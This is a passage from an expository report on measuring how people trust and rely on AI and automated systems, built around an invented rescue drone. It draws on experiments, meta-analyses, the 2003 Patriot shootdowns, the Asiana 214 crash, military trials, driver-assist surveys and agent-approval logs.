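σ²(person) / [σ²(person) + σ²(AI)],

where σ is the typical size of each one's error. If the operator is typically out by 2 kilometres and the agent by 1, the best weight is 4/5. An operator who splits the difference every time looks balanced but gives the agent too little weight.

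Operators can respond to an alarm's silence as well as its sound, so researchers measure the two responses separately. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance on silence is not checking when it doesn't. For the drone, compliance is the share of flags for which the operator sends a party, and reliance on silence is the share of unflagged pictures she never opens.

False alarms mainly discourage compliance, and missed events mainly discourage reliance on silence. Suppose the engineers make the drone more sensitive, so that it misses fewer people but flags more boulders. The operator may start ignoring flags and also stop checking the stored pictures that the drone didn't flag. Her overall trust rating could still stay at 5. A test containing only flagged images would detect that she ignores flags, but not that she neglects the unflagged pictures, which could cause the team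 to miss a walker the drone failed to flag.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

The operator in the first example seems to rely on the drone both too little and too much. Her team scores below the drone alone, which suggests she should follow it more. But she accepts six of the ten wrong answers that she had the knowledge to reject, which suggests she should follow it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traces this contradiction to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That definition combines how often a person follows the AI with how well she chooses when to follow it.

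Guo and colleagues separate the two by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely each party is to be right and chooses between their answers. They calculate four scores, here as images correct out of 100:

- The baseline is the better of the two parties working alone, which is 80.
- The benchmark is the best score anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers on each image. An ideal chooser would follow the drone on the 20 images that only it had right and the operator on her 10, for a score of 90.
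- The ceiling is the best possible score for someone who switches as often as the operator does. She switches 20 times and the ideal chooser also switches 20 times, so the ceiling is 90 too.
- Her actual score is 78.

The gap between baseline and benchmark, here 10 images, is the most that combining the two parties could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − ceiling) / (benchmark − baseline)

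discrimination loss = (ceiling − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

The operator's reliance loss is 0 and her discrimination loss is 12/10, or 1.2. She follows the drone exactly as often as she should, so her loss comes entirely from following it on the wrong images. Someone who switched on a random two thirds of the disagreements would score 76.7 on average, so her judgement about when to switch raised her score by little more than one image.

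Two other invented operators help to show what the losses mean:

| Operator | Switches, out of 30 | Score | Ceiling | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first operator | 20 | 78 | 90 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Follows the drone too often, but resists only when it is wrong | 27 | 83 | 83 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Follows the drone every time | 30 | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 0 |

The second operator over-relies on the drone but still outperforms it. The third has a switching rate of 100 per cent, which leaves no choice about when to switch, so this operator has no discrimination loss despite making no distinctions. Testers should therefore always report the switching rate alongside discrimination loss.

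The remedies differ as well. An operator who follows the drone too often may only need to know how accurate it is. The first operator needs help telling correct flags from incorrect ones, such as a warning that the canopy is dense. Telling her that the drone is right 80 per cent of the time would not help, since she already follows it at the right rate.

The benchmark of 90 is too high, because it assumes the ideal chooser can always tell which party is right, and some errors follow no pattern that anyone could learn. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases and allowing the ideal chooser one rule per group. Suppose that, in the 30 disagreements, the drone is right in 14 of the 16 over moor and 6 of the 14 under trees. The best rule is to follow the drone over moor and the operator under trees, which scores 60 + 14 + 8 = 82. The first operator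 falls 4 images short of this benchmark. She loses about 0.6 of them by switching slightly too often and about 3.4 by switching on the wrong images, so the diagnosis is the same.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three published experiments. One was the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, described earlier, in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's answers, right or wrong. The participants followed the AI too often, but nearly all of their loss came from misjudging which answers to accept. In the second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser would have gained almost nothing from their judgement. No display could have made the team clearly better than the AI alone, and the experimenters could have discovered this before recruiting anyone for the assisted part.

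In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before they saw the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making operators judge first may therefore keep them from following the drone too often, but it may not help them see when the drone is wrong.

The scores don't have to be counts of correct answers. The rescue team could count a missed person as twenty times worse than a wasted trip, which would change the best switching rate. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. It assumes that people choose one of two answers, while an operator estimating a distance can pick a number in between. It also can't show whether someone chose badly because she misjudged the AI or herself. And anything a team does to reduce one loss will probably affect the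 other.

### Is the team better than its better member?

A person can beat her unaided score just by agreeing more often with an AI that is better than she is. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that there is then no reason to involve her, unless the law or ethics requires it. The harder test is whether the person and the AI together do better than whichever of them does better alone.

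Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, by 0.23. The example of the operator and her 78 images is consistent with both findings.

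The average covers a very wide range of results, and much of it depends on who is better to begin with. When the person outperformed the AI, the team beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed the person, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and others, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
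|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. The experiments don't test this directly, but it would account for the bird result, which simply averaging the person and the AI could not produce. It also suggests that rescuers with years of practice at reading aerial pictures might benefit from using a drone even if novices using it do worse than the drone alone.

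Teams did worse than their better member mainly on decisions. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, they did better than that member by 0.19, although with only 34 results this gain could be chance. Neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. In over 95 per cent of cases, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving each party the parts it did better, and their results were too uncertain to show a benefit. For the rescue team, this might mean letting the drone clear open moor by itself while the operator looks at every picture of woodland.

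Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported separate results for the person, the AI and the team, which excludes tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone. Researchers may also have chosen tasks unlike those people use AI for in practice. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, and AI now outperforms people on more tasks than it did then. If the pattern still holds, more teams will do worse than the AI alone.

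Some of the loss may come from how researchers run experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses all 74 studies from a meta-analysis, probably the one by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had the same main finding and also included 74 papers. Most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn, for example by not telling them which answers had been right. Studies that gave this feedback had somewhat better team results. Explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they didn't, possibly because people can't learn which explanations to believe if they never find out whether the AI was right.

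These comparisons are between studies that differ in many other ways, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. The rescue team could easily run one by telling half the operators after each training flight which flags had been genuine, and telling the other half only at the end of the season.

### Advice in fluent language

Recent experiments still find that explanations make people agree more without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations increased acceptance by about as much for wrong advice as for right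 advice, yet the overall score rose, as it did with the fuller drone display in the earlier example.

People tend to believe plausible explanations without checking them closely, so *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing a supporting explanation only when a user's trust is low and she is most likely to reject good advice. This would require estimating her trust continuously. The design succeeds if it reduces under-reliance by more than it increases over-reliance.

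One way to measure reliance is to record what people read before they decide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could use the AI's explanation, the underlying evidence, or both. Those who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often. Two operators may accept the same proposal, one after opening the flight log and the other after reading only the agent's summary, but only the first would have caught a false summary.

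RAIR and RSR are harder to calculate for a language model than for the drone. Few coordinators will write their own complete search plan before they see the agent's, and the plan they finally adopt will often mix their ideas with the agent's. Testers can instead pick a few decisions that any plan must contain, such as whether to close the north gully and where to send the second ground party. They ask for the coordinator's view on those decisions before showing the agent's plan, then compare it with the agent's plan and the final one.

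Some advice has no right answer to score against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) deals with personal and moral advice, which can influence people even when it is inconsistent. Testers can still measure how far people move towards such advice, but not whether they were right to. The paper also cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. This is a drawback of RAIR and RSR, which leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's. If an agent and a coordinator both want to close the gully, but the agent's reason is false, neither measure will show that the coordinator accepted that reason.

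### Gaze, heartbeat, sweat and brain activity

Some researchers look for signs of trust in the body, because sensors can record continuously and don't interrupt the work. The common measures are:

| Measure | What the equipment records | What can produce a change |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest, how often and for how long | Suspicion, interest, a cluttered screen, the demands of the task |
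| Heart | Heart rate, and variation in the time between beats | Stress, effort, movement, caffeine |
| Skin | How well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweating | Alarm, excitement, effort, heat |
| Brain | Electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), or changes in blood oxygen | Attention, workload, surprise, movement of the head |

There is little evidence that bodily signals measure trust, although an operator who trusts the drone might be expected to check it less and stay calmer when it changes mode. Ficke, Carmody and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* that most gaze studies found links with performance rather than trust, but newer ones have built predictive models from eye-tracking data. They describe physiological equipment in general as potentially costly and intrusive, and say that its signals,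 used alone, are hard to distinguish from those of other states of mind.

If the operator's skin conductance jumps when the word SWEEP appears, she may distrust sweep mode, but she may also be worried about the walker, annoyed at the extra work, or startled by a radio call that came a second earlier. The sensor would record much the same jump in each case. A calm trace is no easier to interpret, since it could come from an operator who trusts the drone or from one who hasn't noticed the change.

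Testers can narrow down the causes by changing one thing at a time. If the same operators fly the same route with the same workload, and only the drone's error rate differs, a consistent difference in their signals is probably related to the errors, though it could reflect frustration rather than lost trust. Testers also need a resting measurement for each operator, because normal heart rates and sweating differ greatly between people. For a mountain rescue team, the most practical use of these measures is to mark moments to ask about in the debrief.

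### Stated trust and behaviour in the same people

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on matching trust to a system's abilities and found that most studies do not explicitly separate trust from reliance. None of the 96 was a field study. Among the laboratory studies, 29 reported recruiting students and 8 reported recruiting experts.

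In studies that measured both stated trust or reliance and actual behaviour in the same people, the link ranges from moderate to negligible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on the AI and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in following advice. If both measures follow a bell curve, only 64 per cent of the people who are above average in stated reliance are also above average in following advice, which makes the rating a poor basis for deciding which operators need training. The questions also asked about reliance, which is closer to behaviour than trust is.

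Schemmer and colleagues asked participants four questions about trust after the hotel reviews. People who trusted the AI more followed slightly more of its correct advice and resisted slightly less of its wrong advice. The standardised coefficients were only 0.06 and −0.05, so even a large difference in trust went with only a tiny difference in behaviour. People who saw highlighted words took more of the correct advice than people who didn't. Trust ratings were almost identical with and without highlighting, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so a team that measured only trust would have missed this effect.

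Other studies disagree about whether stated trust correlates with reliance. The Institute for Defense Analyses found no correlation between scores on its trust scale and reliance in its own experiment. Ficke and colleagues say that measures of use generally correlate highly with trust. They describe an experiment by Freedy and others in which people supervised armed agents protecting a convoy and could take over by hand. How often people overrode the agents correlated with their trust scores. The experimenters read frequent overriding as too little trust and rare overriding as too much, but the number of overrides can't show either unless it is compared with the number of mistakes the agents made. Three overrides, for example, would be far too few if the agents made twelve mistakes.

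Weak correlations can come partly from imprecise measurement. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of the trust score × reliability of the behaviour score).

If two measures had reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.425 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.63. In the hotel experiment, each of the two rates was based on only about four reviews per person, so even a strong correlation would have looked weak. Testers who want to compare trust with behaviour therefore need many decisions from each operator.

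A correlation also doesn't show whether trust or reliance came first. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which trust leads drivers to rely on a system, and their experience of relying on it then changes their trust. It cites a study of 15 drivers who used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on ten drives over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. A rescue team that compares trust with reliance during the first flight may therefore get a different answer from one that waits until the sixth.

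Hours of use are a poor measure of experience, and Walker and colleagues suggest counting the distinct situations a person has met instead. Even if an operator's trust and reliance match closely over 50 flights over moorland, neither will predict what she does on her first flight over snow.

### Why trust and reliance part

The overloaded operator described at the start relied on the drone without trusting it. Trusting a system without relying on it every time can also be sensible. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a person may trust an adviser in general and still reject one recommendation she judges wrong. If she is right, her reliance is better calibrated than a comparison with her trust score would suggest.

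Researchers have suggested several reasons why trust and reliance part, and a team can test each of them:

| Explanation | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | She accepts flags unread because forty are waiting | Give the same operators four flags at a time, then forty |
| Orders | The team leader has said to follow the drone | Vary the instruction, and ask what would happen if she refused |
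| No alternative | Fog has grounded the helicopter and hidden the slope | Add a usable second source, such as a ground party nearby |
| Low self-confidence | She thinks she is worse than the drone at reading snow | Ask how sure she is of her own answer before she sees the drone's |

Ficke and colleagues report that over-reliance typically occurs when operators are very busy or doubt that they can do the task themselves. By 1992, Lee and Moray had identified trust and self-confidence as the main attitudes behind reliance. An operator who rates her trust in the drone at 4 and her confidence in herself at 2 may follow it more than one who rates them at 6 and 7. Testers who ask only about trust in the drone won't be able to explain this difference, so they should ask about self-confidence alongside it.

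The remedy depends on why the operator follows bad advice. If she follows it because forty flags are waiting, teaching her about the drone's weaknesses won't help, but adding a second operator might. If she follows it because she underrates her own ability, the tester can show her the images that she judged correctly and the drone got wrong.

A test that obliges people to use the system cannot measure their reliance on it. If orders require every flag to go to a ground party, the acceptance rate will be 100 per cent whether or not operators believe the flags. The pressure can also be less obvious. Operators may think they are there to show off the new drone, or rejecting a flag may take six steps when accepting it takes one. Testers have to give operators a real choice, with a workable alternative to the system and consequences for choosing badly either way.

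A compulsory test can still measure workload, awareness and how well the team performs under the rule. The tester can also ask the operator to note, before each party leaves, whether she would have sent it on her own authority. Her notes would show where she disagrees with the drone, but they wouldn't reliably show what she would have done, because some operators who write "no" would have sent the party anyway.

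## Field trials, accidents and records of use

An operator in a test knows that no walker will die if she accepts a bad flag. She is probably also more alert than on an ordinary shift, because someone is watching her. Accidents, trials with serving personnel and records of everyday use can show what people do when the work is real, or nearly so. But testers have much less control in these settings. They can seldom assign people to different displays at random, and they often don't know what the right decision would have been.

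### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at threats. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is much more likely. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

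The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

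The crew noticed the symbol and knew what it meant, but they were wrong to believe it. A probe of their perception would have found nothing wrong. The software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover weapons from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted that definition. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice at spotting false alarms.

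The Tornado's crew lacked a signal too. Their identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and some power failures of this kind produced no warning in the cockpit. They could have followed a procedure for returning without the equipment, but only if they had known it wasn't working.

After this accident, commanders wanted to check each target again before firing. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track, where its own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and it destroyed the aircraft.

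Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that would lead to. The paper check for mode confusion described earlier could have found the problem. The same order prepares a launcher in one mode and fires it in the other, so anyone who gives the order needs to see the mode.

People who have studied the shootdowns disagree about how much to expect of the crews. Razin and Alexander say the operators had the time and ability to examine both tracks and stop the engagements. The Ministry of Defence says the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time available at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments,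 but the difference matters because a minute might be enough to question a track and ten seconds probably isn't. Hawley also argues that people are very bad at watching a system for hours and then stepping in correctly. He attributes the reprimand that an Army board recommended for the officer in the second case to hindsight.

### What the Patriot tests had left out

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft over 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per engagement. Razin and Alexander report that before the war, testers had fired at aircraft a few times, tracked tens of passes by live aircraft and simulated hundreds of flight paths.

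A sample that small cannot rule out a rare error. Suppose testers had simulated 500 friendly flights and Patriot had classified every one correctly. A common rule of thumb puts the upper 95 per cent limit on the error rate at 3/*n*, here 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. At that rate, 41,000 flights would produce 246 false tracks. This estimate also assumes that the wartime flights resembled the simulated ones, but many had features that the testers had never tried.

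Hawley's 2007 report says that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. The developers assumed that operators would make up for this, and nobody tested the assumption. The Defense Science Board reports a similar problem with the identification equipment, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. Testing the assumption about operators would have been simple by the standards of this field. Testers could have shown trained crews some false tracks among the real ones and counted how many the crews caught.

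Evaluators relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. These can reveal an awkward control or a confusing symbol, but Hawley points out that operators who don't yet know what a new function requires them to do can't report what they are missing. Test planners also classed soldiers' performance as support for the system and left it out of the system's performance, so a launcher that fired at the wrong aircraft would count as having worked.

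Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army in an unpublished paper in 1992 and any earlier warning looks wise after an accident. But the Defense Science Board also concluded that the system was too automatic for the conditions and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more control.

After the war, the Army tested new Patriot software with a unit of soldiers, and Hawley's team watched them train. The soldiers completed the scheduled training events but didn't reach the required performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still frequent. These results were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

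The Army now has trainees practise on incidents like those of 2003 and teaches them to question the system's classification of a track. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made similar errors in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. A test that repeats a well-known accident can therefore give too favourable a result. The rescue team's test would need to include seeded errors of a kind that its operators haven't discussed in training.

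### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco airport while trying to land, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. As the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains, the pilots lost automatic control of their speed in four steps:

1. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster.
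2. The altitude set in the autopilot was higher than the aircraft, so the autopilot began to climb.
3. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. This put the autothrottle, which normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control speed at all.

The display signalled the change to the new mode for ten seconds, according to a conference talk by two of the investigators that AeroSafety World reported. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed it. The instructor, whose job was to monitor the flight, was busy with the flaps when the pilot flying chose the mode in step 1, and the pilot flying did not say aloud what he was selecting.

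He also misunderstood the system. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) quotes the NTSB's full report, in which the pilot says he thought the autothrottle was "always working". He expected it to add power if the aircraft became too slow, but that feature didn't operate in HOLD. Because he believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, he had little reason to check it himself. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice that the speed was too low, and the pilot flying took at least 24. By the time they tried to climb away, the aircraft was no longer able to do so.

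The crew might have noticed a larger HOLD label, but a pilot who thought the autothrottle protected him in every mode could have read it and carried on. Lacagnina adds that investigators found similar misunderstandings among other Asiana pilots and instructors, so the mistake was probably not his alone.

Earlier testing had found the behaviour. FlightGlobal reports that a test pilot for the US regulator encountered it in the Boeing 787, a newer aircraft. He saw the speed falling and waited because he believed the autothrottle would "wake up", but eventually added power himself. After test flights in 2011, the European regulator remarked that pilots might see the gap in protection as an "inconsistency", although the rules didn't require that protection. Both regulators were checking an aircraft, but the test pilot had also discovered a false belief that a skilled pilot could easily hold. The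 obvious next step would have been to ask a sample of airline pilots what the autothrottle does in HOLD.

The airline had some warning too. One of its ground instructors told the NTSB that he had taught students about the exception, including the pilot who was flying. If so, a quiz at the end of that lesson would probably have shown that the pilot understood it. By the time of the accident, the pilot had flown the 777 with passengers for only 33.5 hours. AeroSafety World mentions a 2012 study in which 60 per cent of pilots said it took them about three months of regular flying to feel comfortable with their understanding of the automatic systems. A knowledge test is more useful some weeks after training, and again after the operator has had time to form habits.

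Asiana argued that the aircraft should have been designed to keep its speed in HOLD, according to KQED. The airline had an interest in blaming the design, and the NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of speed first among the causes. But the NTSB also listed the complexity of the automatic systems, and their inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) recommends better training and a review of how the 777 controls its speed. The NTSB also listed fatigue as a contributing factor, and the instructor was teaching on a flight for the first time. Because these factors occurred together, nobody can say whether the mode confusion alone would have caused a crash.

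Accident investigators study flights that ended badly, so it is hard to tell from their reports how dangerous any one mistake is. The Asiana crew should have abandoned the landing at 500 feet, because the engines were at idle and the aircraft was descending too fast. But according to the NTSB report, crews continue about 97 per cent of such unstable approaches, and nearly all of them land safely. An investigator who looked only at crashes would miss how common the practice is, which an airline's own records would show. Similarly, to estimate the risk of a false belief about the autothrottle, someone would have to find out how many 777 pilots held the same belief and never came to harm.

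Testers can best use an accident as a source of scenarios. It proves that a certain chain of events can happen to trained people, and it provides details that a designer of seeded errors might not invent. In the drone version of the Asiana scenario, an operator would give a command that switches off a protection she is counting on, without alerting her. For example, redrawing the route by hand might cancel the automatic return on low battery.

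### Three military programmes

Trials with serving personnel let testers plan the events and still use people who do the job. However, armed forces often announce a trial without publishing its data, which makes the trial difficult for outsiders to assess.

The US Air Force ran a series of experiments in 2025 called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third, which DVIDS, the American military's media service, describes, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with planning tools from six companies and one Air Force team. The tools proposed courses of action, such as which route a bomber should take and which aircraft should support it. The officer in charge gave these figures:

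| | People using traditional methods | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Options that were viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tools |

These measurements of speed and plan quality suggest that the tools could be very useful, but they compare the best machines with typical people. The account omits how many plans there were, who judged them and whether the judges knew which came from a machine. It also describes the tools as "up to 90% faster", but a fall from 19 minutes to less than one is a cut of about 95 per cent, so the figures may come from different comparisons.

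The account reports that trust rose steadily during the experiment and cites participants' remarks as evidence. One lieutenant, who began as a sceptic, found that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and said that this increased her trust. She may well have been right to trust the tools more, and her comment shows that she expected to have to improve their plans. But there are no questionnaire scores from before and after the experiment, and no count of how often operators rejected a bad plan.

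Such a count would be hard to get from the best tool's ordinary output. If 97 plans in 100 are valid, an operator who approves everything makes only three mistakes, and three cases are too few to assess her judgement. The testers would have to add more invalid plans, including some that look good until the operator compares them with a message about the weather or fuel. The officer in charge also said that his team observed no "hallucinations", meaning false or irrelevant outputs. Without knowing how the team looked for them, a reader can't tell whether there were none or they were hard to spot.

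A British trial in October 2025 was closer to a controlled experiment on trust. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) worked with the American military research agency DARPA to test whether medics would delegate triage, the decision about whom to treat first, to AI, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. The researchers chose dilemmas with no correct answer, such as whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim, or whether to favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable.

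Participants first worked through cases on a desktop and in virtual reality, which showed the researchers what each person prioritized. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or didn't. Participants reviewed this medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

If participants had known that the medic was artificial, some would have refused to delegate to any machine and others might have assumed that a machine would be impartial. Either attitude could have hidden the effect of shared priorities. But because participants were not told, the trial measures their willingness to delegate to a medic they had no reason to think was artificial. A soldier who would hand over decisions to that medic might take them back on learning what it was. The researchers could measure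 this by telling a second group from the start and comparing the two groups.

Even a large effect would not show calibrated trust, because the trial's questions have no correct answers. The researchers can tell whether people prefer a decision-maker who resembles them, but not whether delegating was wise. An AI could share a medic's priorities exactly and still misread a pulse. Dstl's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or any results, so for now the trial is useful mainly as an example of how to design such a test.

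DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tried to measure pilots' trust in AI during flight. In 2021 the agency described work at the University of Iowa, where researchers fitted a two-seat jet trainer with sensors that recorded a pilot's bodily responses. The pilot being studied sat in the back, while a safety pilot in front moved the controls by following cues from an AI, so that the AI seemed to the pilot in the back to be flying the aircraft. The setup resembled the Wizard of Oz method, except that the software made the decisions and the safety pilot only carried them out.

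The arrangement exposed pilots to real acceleration and some real danger, which no online experiment can do. It also made bodily signals even harder to interpret than usual, because a tight turn raises a pilot's heart rate even if he trusts the AI completely. For comparison, the researchers would need the same pilot to sit through the same turns knowing that a human was flying. The pilot's attention is easier to interpret. If he has another task, such as directing other aircraft, testers can record how often he stops to check on the flying, and whether he does so more when the AI is about to make a poor move.

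### What drivers think partial automation does

Many cars can steer and keep their distance while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. Millions of people use these systems without special training, so drivers are a better guide than pilots to how the public will treat AI.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, tested the effect of product names in a 2019 survey of more than 2,000 drivers. It asked them what would be safe to do while using systems called Autopilot, Super Cruise, ProPilot Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and Traffic Jam Assist, without naming the makers. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33 per cent for any other name. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the other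 systems.

Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving. People guessed wrongly in both directions, as one would expect if they had only a name to go on. The survey shows that a name can set a driver's expectations before the car displays any signal, but not how long those expectations last once someone owns the car.

IIHS approached that question in 2022 by surveying about 600 regular users, roughly 200 for each of three systems. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their vehicles as self-driving, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Regular use had clearly not taught everyone that they were still the driver. The differences between systems may come from the name, the advertising or the way each system monitors its driver. They may also come from the users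 themselves, since somebody who likes the idea of a self-driving car may choose the brand that seems to offer one. These explanations are hard to separate because IIHS can't assign cars to people at random, as it could with names in a survey.

People's survey answers may also differ from their behavior on the road. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla for about a month and covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car gave them 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds, often by nudging the wheel. A log of response times would make them look attentive, but a driver can learn to nudge the wheel when warned and then go back to her phone. With only 14 volunteers, the study can show that drivers can adapt this way but gives only a rough idea of how common it is.

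Crash counts cover far more drivers than field trials but give testers less information about causes. Razin and Alexander report that Tesla's cars account for 91 per cent of crashes related to self-driving features. They attribute many of these to over-trust, noting that the public also trusted Tesla more than any other company to develop safe autonomous vehicles. The percentage isn't good evidence of over-trust, though the over-trust may be real. If nine in ten of the miles driven with such features were in Teslas, equal risk per mile would give Tesla about 90 per cent of the crashes. Makers whose cars report crashes automatically will also seem to have more of them. A fair comparison needs the number of miles driven on similar roads with the system on, and some record of what the driver was looking at.

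### Approving what a software agent does

Programmers now supervise AI agents that edit files and run commands on their computers. An agent may ask permission before each action, and the user can approve it, refuse it or tell the agent to stop asking. Because the software can log each response, the agent's developers can collect far more records of supervision than an experiment could.

Anthropic published some records of how people use its agent Claude Code in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with several hundred sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. In another article that year, the company said that users approved 93 per cent of permission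 requests.

Anthropic interprets the first two trends to mean that newcomers check each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate could rise without anyone watching more closely, because people who have switched off approval requests can stop an unwanted action only by interrupting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which goes wrong more often.

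The rise may also come more from cautious users leaving than from individuals changing their behaviour. If half of all new users never let the agent run unchecked and the other half do so in 40 per cent of their sessions, the average is 20 per cent. If the cautious half then stop using the product, the average rises to 40 per cent, although no individual has changed. Following the same people from their first session would show how much of the rise is due to users leaving.

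The approval rate is even harder to interpret, because the log doesn't record which requests the user should have refused. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and two users each approve 930. One user could have refused all 20 harmful requests and the other could have approved them all, yet both would have the same approval rate.

| | Harmful requests refused, out of 20 | Harmless requests refused, out of 980 | Approval rate |
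|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at random, without reading | 1 or 2 | 68 or 69 | 93% |
| Recognises every harmful request | 20 | 50 | 93% |

The first user offers almost no protection, while the second stops everything harmful but is a little too cautious. A company could not distinguish the two users by approval rate alone.

An approval shows that a user allowed an action, but not that she read the request, understood the command or could foresee its effects. Some users have good reasons to approve without reading, for instance when the agent is working on a copy of the files and they will test the result before using it. Turning off the requests is equally ambiguous, since one user may never look at the work again and another may check every changed line at the end. An interruption is somewhat better evidence that the user was paying attention, but she may have stopped the agent because it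 made an error, because it was slow or because she thought of something else she wanted.

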